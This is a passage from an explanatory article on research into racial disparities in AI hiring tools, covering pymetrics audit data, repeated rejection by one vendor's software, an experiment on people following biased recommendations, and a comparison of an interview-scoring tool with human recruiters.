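| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the research team, explains why pooling positions hides these gaps. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the pooled figure. In the actual data, large gaps in the opposite direction were rare, since white applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. Pooling therefore seems to have hidden the severe gaps mainly by averaging them with smaller ones.

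The tenth of positions that failed the test could receive a quarter of Black applicants' applications partly because a gap is easier to detect with more applicants, so the positions that fail tend to be large. Small positions may have equally severe gaps that the test misses. These missed gaps also make occupations hard to compare. After correction, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 13.9% of business and finance positions, 16.7% of computing positions and 3.1% of sales positions. But each group contains only 48 to 115 positions, and more than half of all the positions tested had no occupation code.

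These selection rates don't isolate the effect of race. The groups may have played the games differently for many reasons. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so a low ratio can't show that equally suitable applicants got different scores. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and most of those who gave a country lived outside the United States, so the American rule is only a benchmark here and doesn't establish whether the selection was legal.

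The Stanford summary describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%. The summary also concludes that the tools increase racial bias, which this evidence doesn't establish because the study doesn't compare the same jobs with and without the tool.

A name test would have missed all of these disparities, as in the invented rowing example. The pymetrics programs used only data from the games, so changing an applicant's name would not have changed their output.

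### Rejected by the same system again and again

A name test treats each decision separately, but real applicants may be screened by the same vendor's software many times. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than we would expect if the decisions were independent. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Some employers also used the same program, so an applicant who failed at one would automatically fail at the other.

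Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on employer contacts in Kline and colleagues' experiment and found that repeated rejections there were no more common than expected by chance. The two datasets differ in countries, job levels and selection rates, so the shared vendor may not be the only reason for the difference. But the result supports Bone and colleagues' concern about many firms adopting one model.

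To see whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its programs. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 programs. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected with their earlier choices, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A small penalty for a name could matter more in such a market, because the applicant would face it in every application.

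### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often keep a person involved in the decision, partly to catch the software's mistakes, but it is uncertain how common this is. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* reports that only 6% of hiring managers let AI advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while a 2024 survey found that 21% of companies reject applicants without any human review.

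*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human review removes racial bias. It analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 online participants across 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had similarly strong work histories, while the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants who left him out had to choose either both White candidates and one of the other two, or one White candidate and both of the others.

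Participants made their first decision without recommendations and then saw three sets that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had created these themselves. Some treated the groups equally and some always favoured one group. The moderately biased ones copied the preference for White candidates that three embedding models had shown in a simulation, or reversed it. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than others:

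| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Equal | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. When the bias was extreme, people resisted only slightly. The recommendations strongly influenced even some participants who rated them as poor. When participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, their choices seemed to become less stereotypical by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

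The experiment makes it unusually easy to follow the software's recommendations. When four candidates are equally good and time is short, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie. Participants also see one set of candidates at a time, so they can't easily spot a pattern in the recommendations. People might overrule a recommendation more often if it favoured a visibly weaker candidate. Inattention was also a problem, since participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, which the researchers excluded.

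The biases were also much larger than those in most tests of language model ratings. Even the moderate version recommended White candidates about three quarters of the time, while gaps in recent rating tests are usually a few percentage points or less. Participants saw a recommendation or none, rather than a score, so the experiment doesn't show what a recruiter would do with scores of 76 and 78. Wilson and colleagues call for tests with scores and with experienced recruiters. Still, a reviewer who doesn't notice a bias this large is unlikely to notice a smaller one.

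### When the recruiters give lower scores than the software

Human review can also introduce a disparity that the software doesn't have. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different interview formats. Most formats asked for recorded answers to five questions, without a live interviewer. Only 40% of those invited to record answers did so, while 85% of those with no interview confirmed that they were still interested. The drop was similar across racial groups, but it shows how much the applicant pool can change before anyone is scored.

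A commercial tool and professional recruiters separately scored 1,019 of the recorded interviews on the same criteria. The tool reads only the transcript. It uses RoBERTa, an older language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing replies, and a program trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Scoring a transcript is closer to a chatbot rating a résumé than the pymetrics games are, but the tool produces its score without a prompt.

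The table compares their scores for underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, with those for White and Asian applicants. The first two rows are in standard deviations from the average:

| | Tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| White and Asian applicants | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Minority share of the top 25% | 37.4% | 30.3% |

The tool therefore scored minority applicants about 0.21 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did. The paper also reports that minorities made up 42.0% of the tool's top 10% and 30.0% of the recruiters' top 10%. That comparison is misleading because the recruiters gave so many tied scores that their "top 10%" contains the same people as their top 25%. The seven-point difference in the top 25% is a fairer comparison.

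Recruiters could hear the applicants, and see them in video interviews, so they may have reacted to accents or appearance. They may also have judged the same words by different standards. Avery and colleagues didn't vary an applicant's race while keeping the answers the same, so their results don't show whether the tool favoured minority applicants, the recruiters penalised them, or both.

The applicants' later careers provide some evidence about whether the tool or the recruiters scored them more accurately. About a year after the applications, the researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80% of them. Applicants the tool scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were in the same analysis, only the tool's significantly predicted a new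 job or role, but the difference between the two was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

This makes it less likely that the tool's higher scores for minorities were mistakes. But its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and finding one depends on other employers, who may have their own biases. Some may have used the same interview platform, whose customers included more than 60% of the Fortune 100. An employer deciding whether to replace its recruiters with a tool needs to test both, because a tool with a small racial gap could still produce a fairer shortlist than the recruiters would.

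### The data that would connect tests with outcomes

To connect a racial gap in a test with lost interviews, researchers would need records from an employer or vendor whose language model scores real applications. For each application, the records would have to include the text that the model read, the instruction, the model version, the score, the threshold, the recruiter's decision and the applicant's self-reported race. Researchers could then run the same applications through the same system under different names, and measure both the effect of the name and the total difference in pass rates between racial groups for the same people and the same job. The pymetrics simulation shows that a vendor can rescore past applicants on a large scale.

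These records still wouldn't show how much the scores influence recruiters, who might have made the same decisions without them. An employer could find out by hiding the scores of randomly chosen applicants and comparing interview rates by race with and without scores. To learn whether the scores identify good workers, the employer would also have to hire some people with low scores, since it can't observe the job performance of people it never hires.

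The main obstacle is access to data. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask applicants about race, and Bommasani and colleagues had access to the data only until the end of 2025. They worry that publishing unfavourable results will make other vendors less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. They also want auditors to report results for each position. New York City's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers into one audit, which could hide the kind of gaps that pooling hid at pymetrics.
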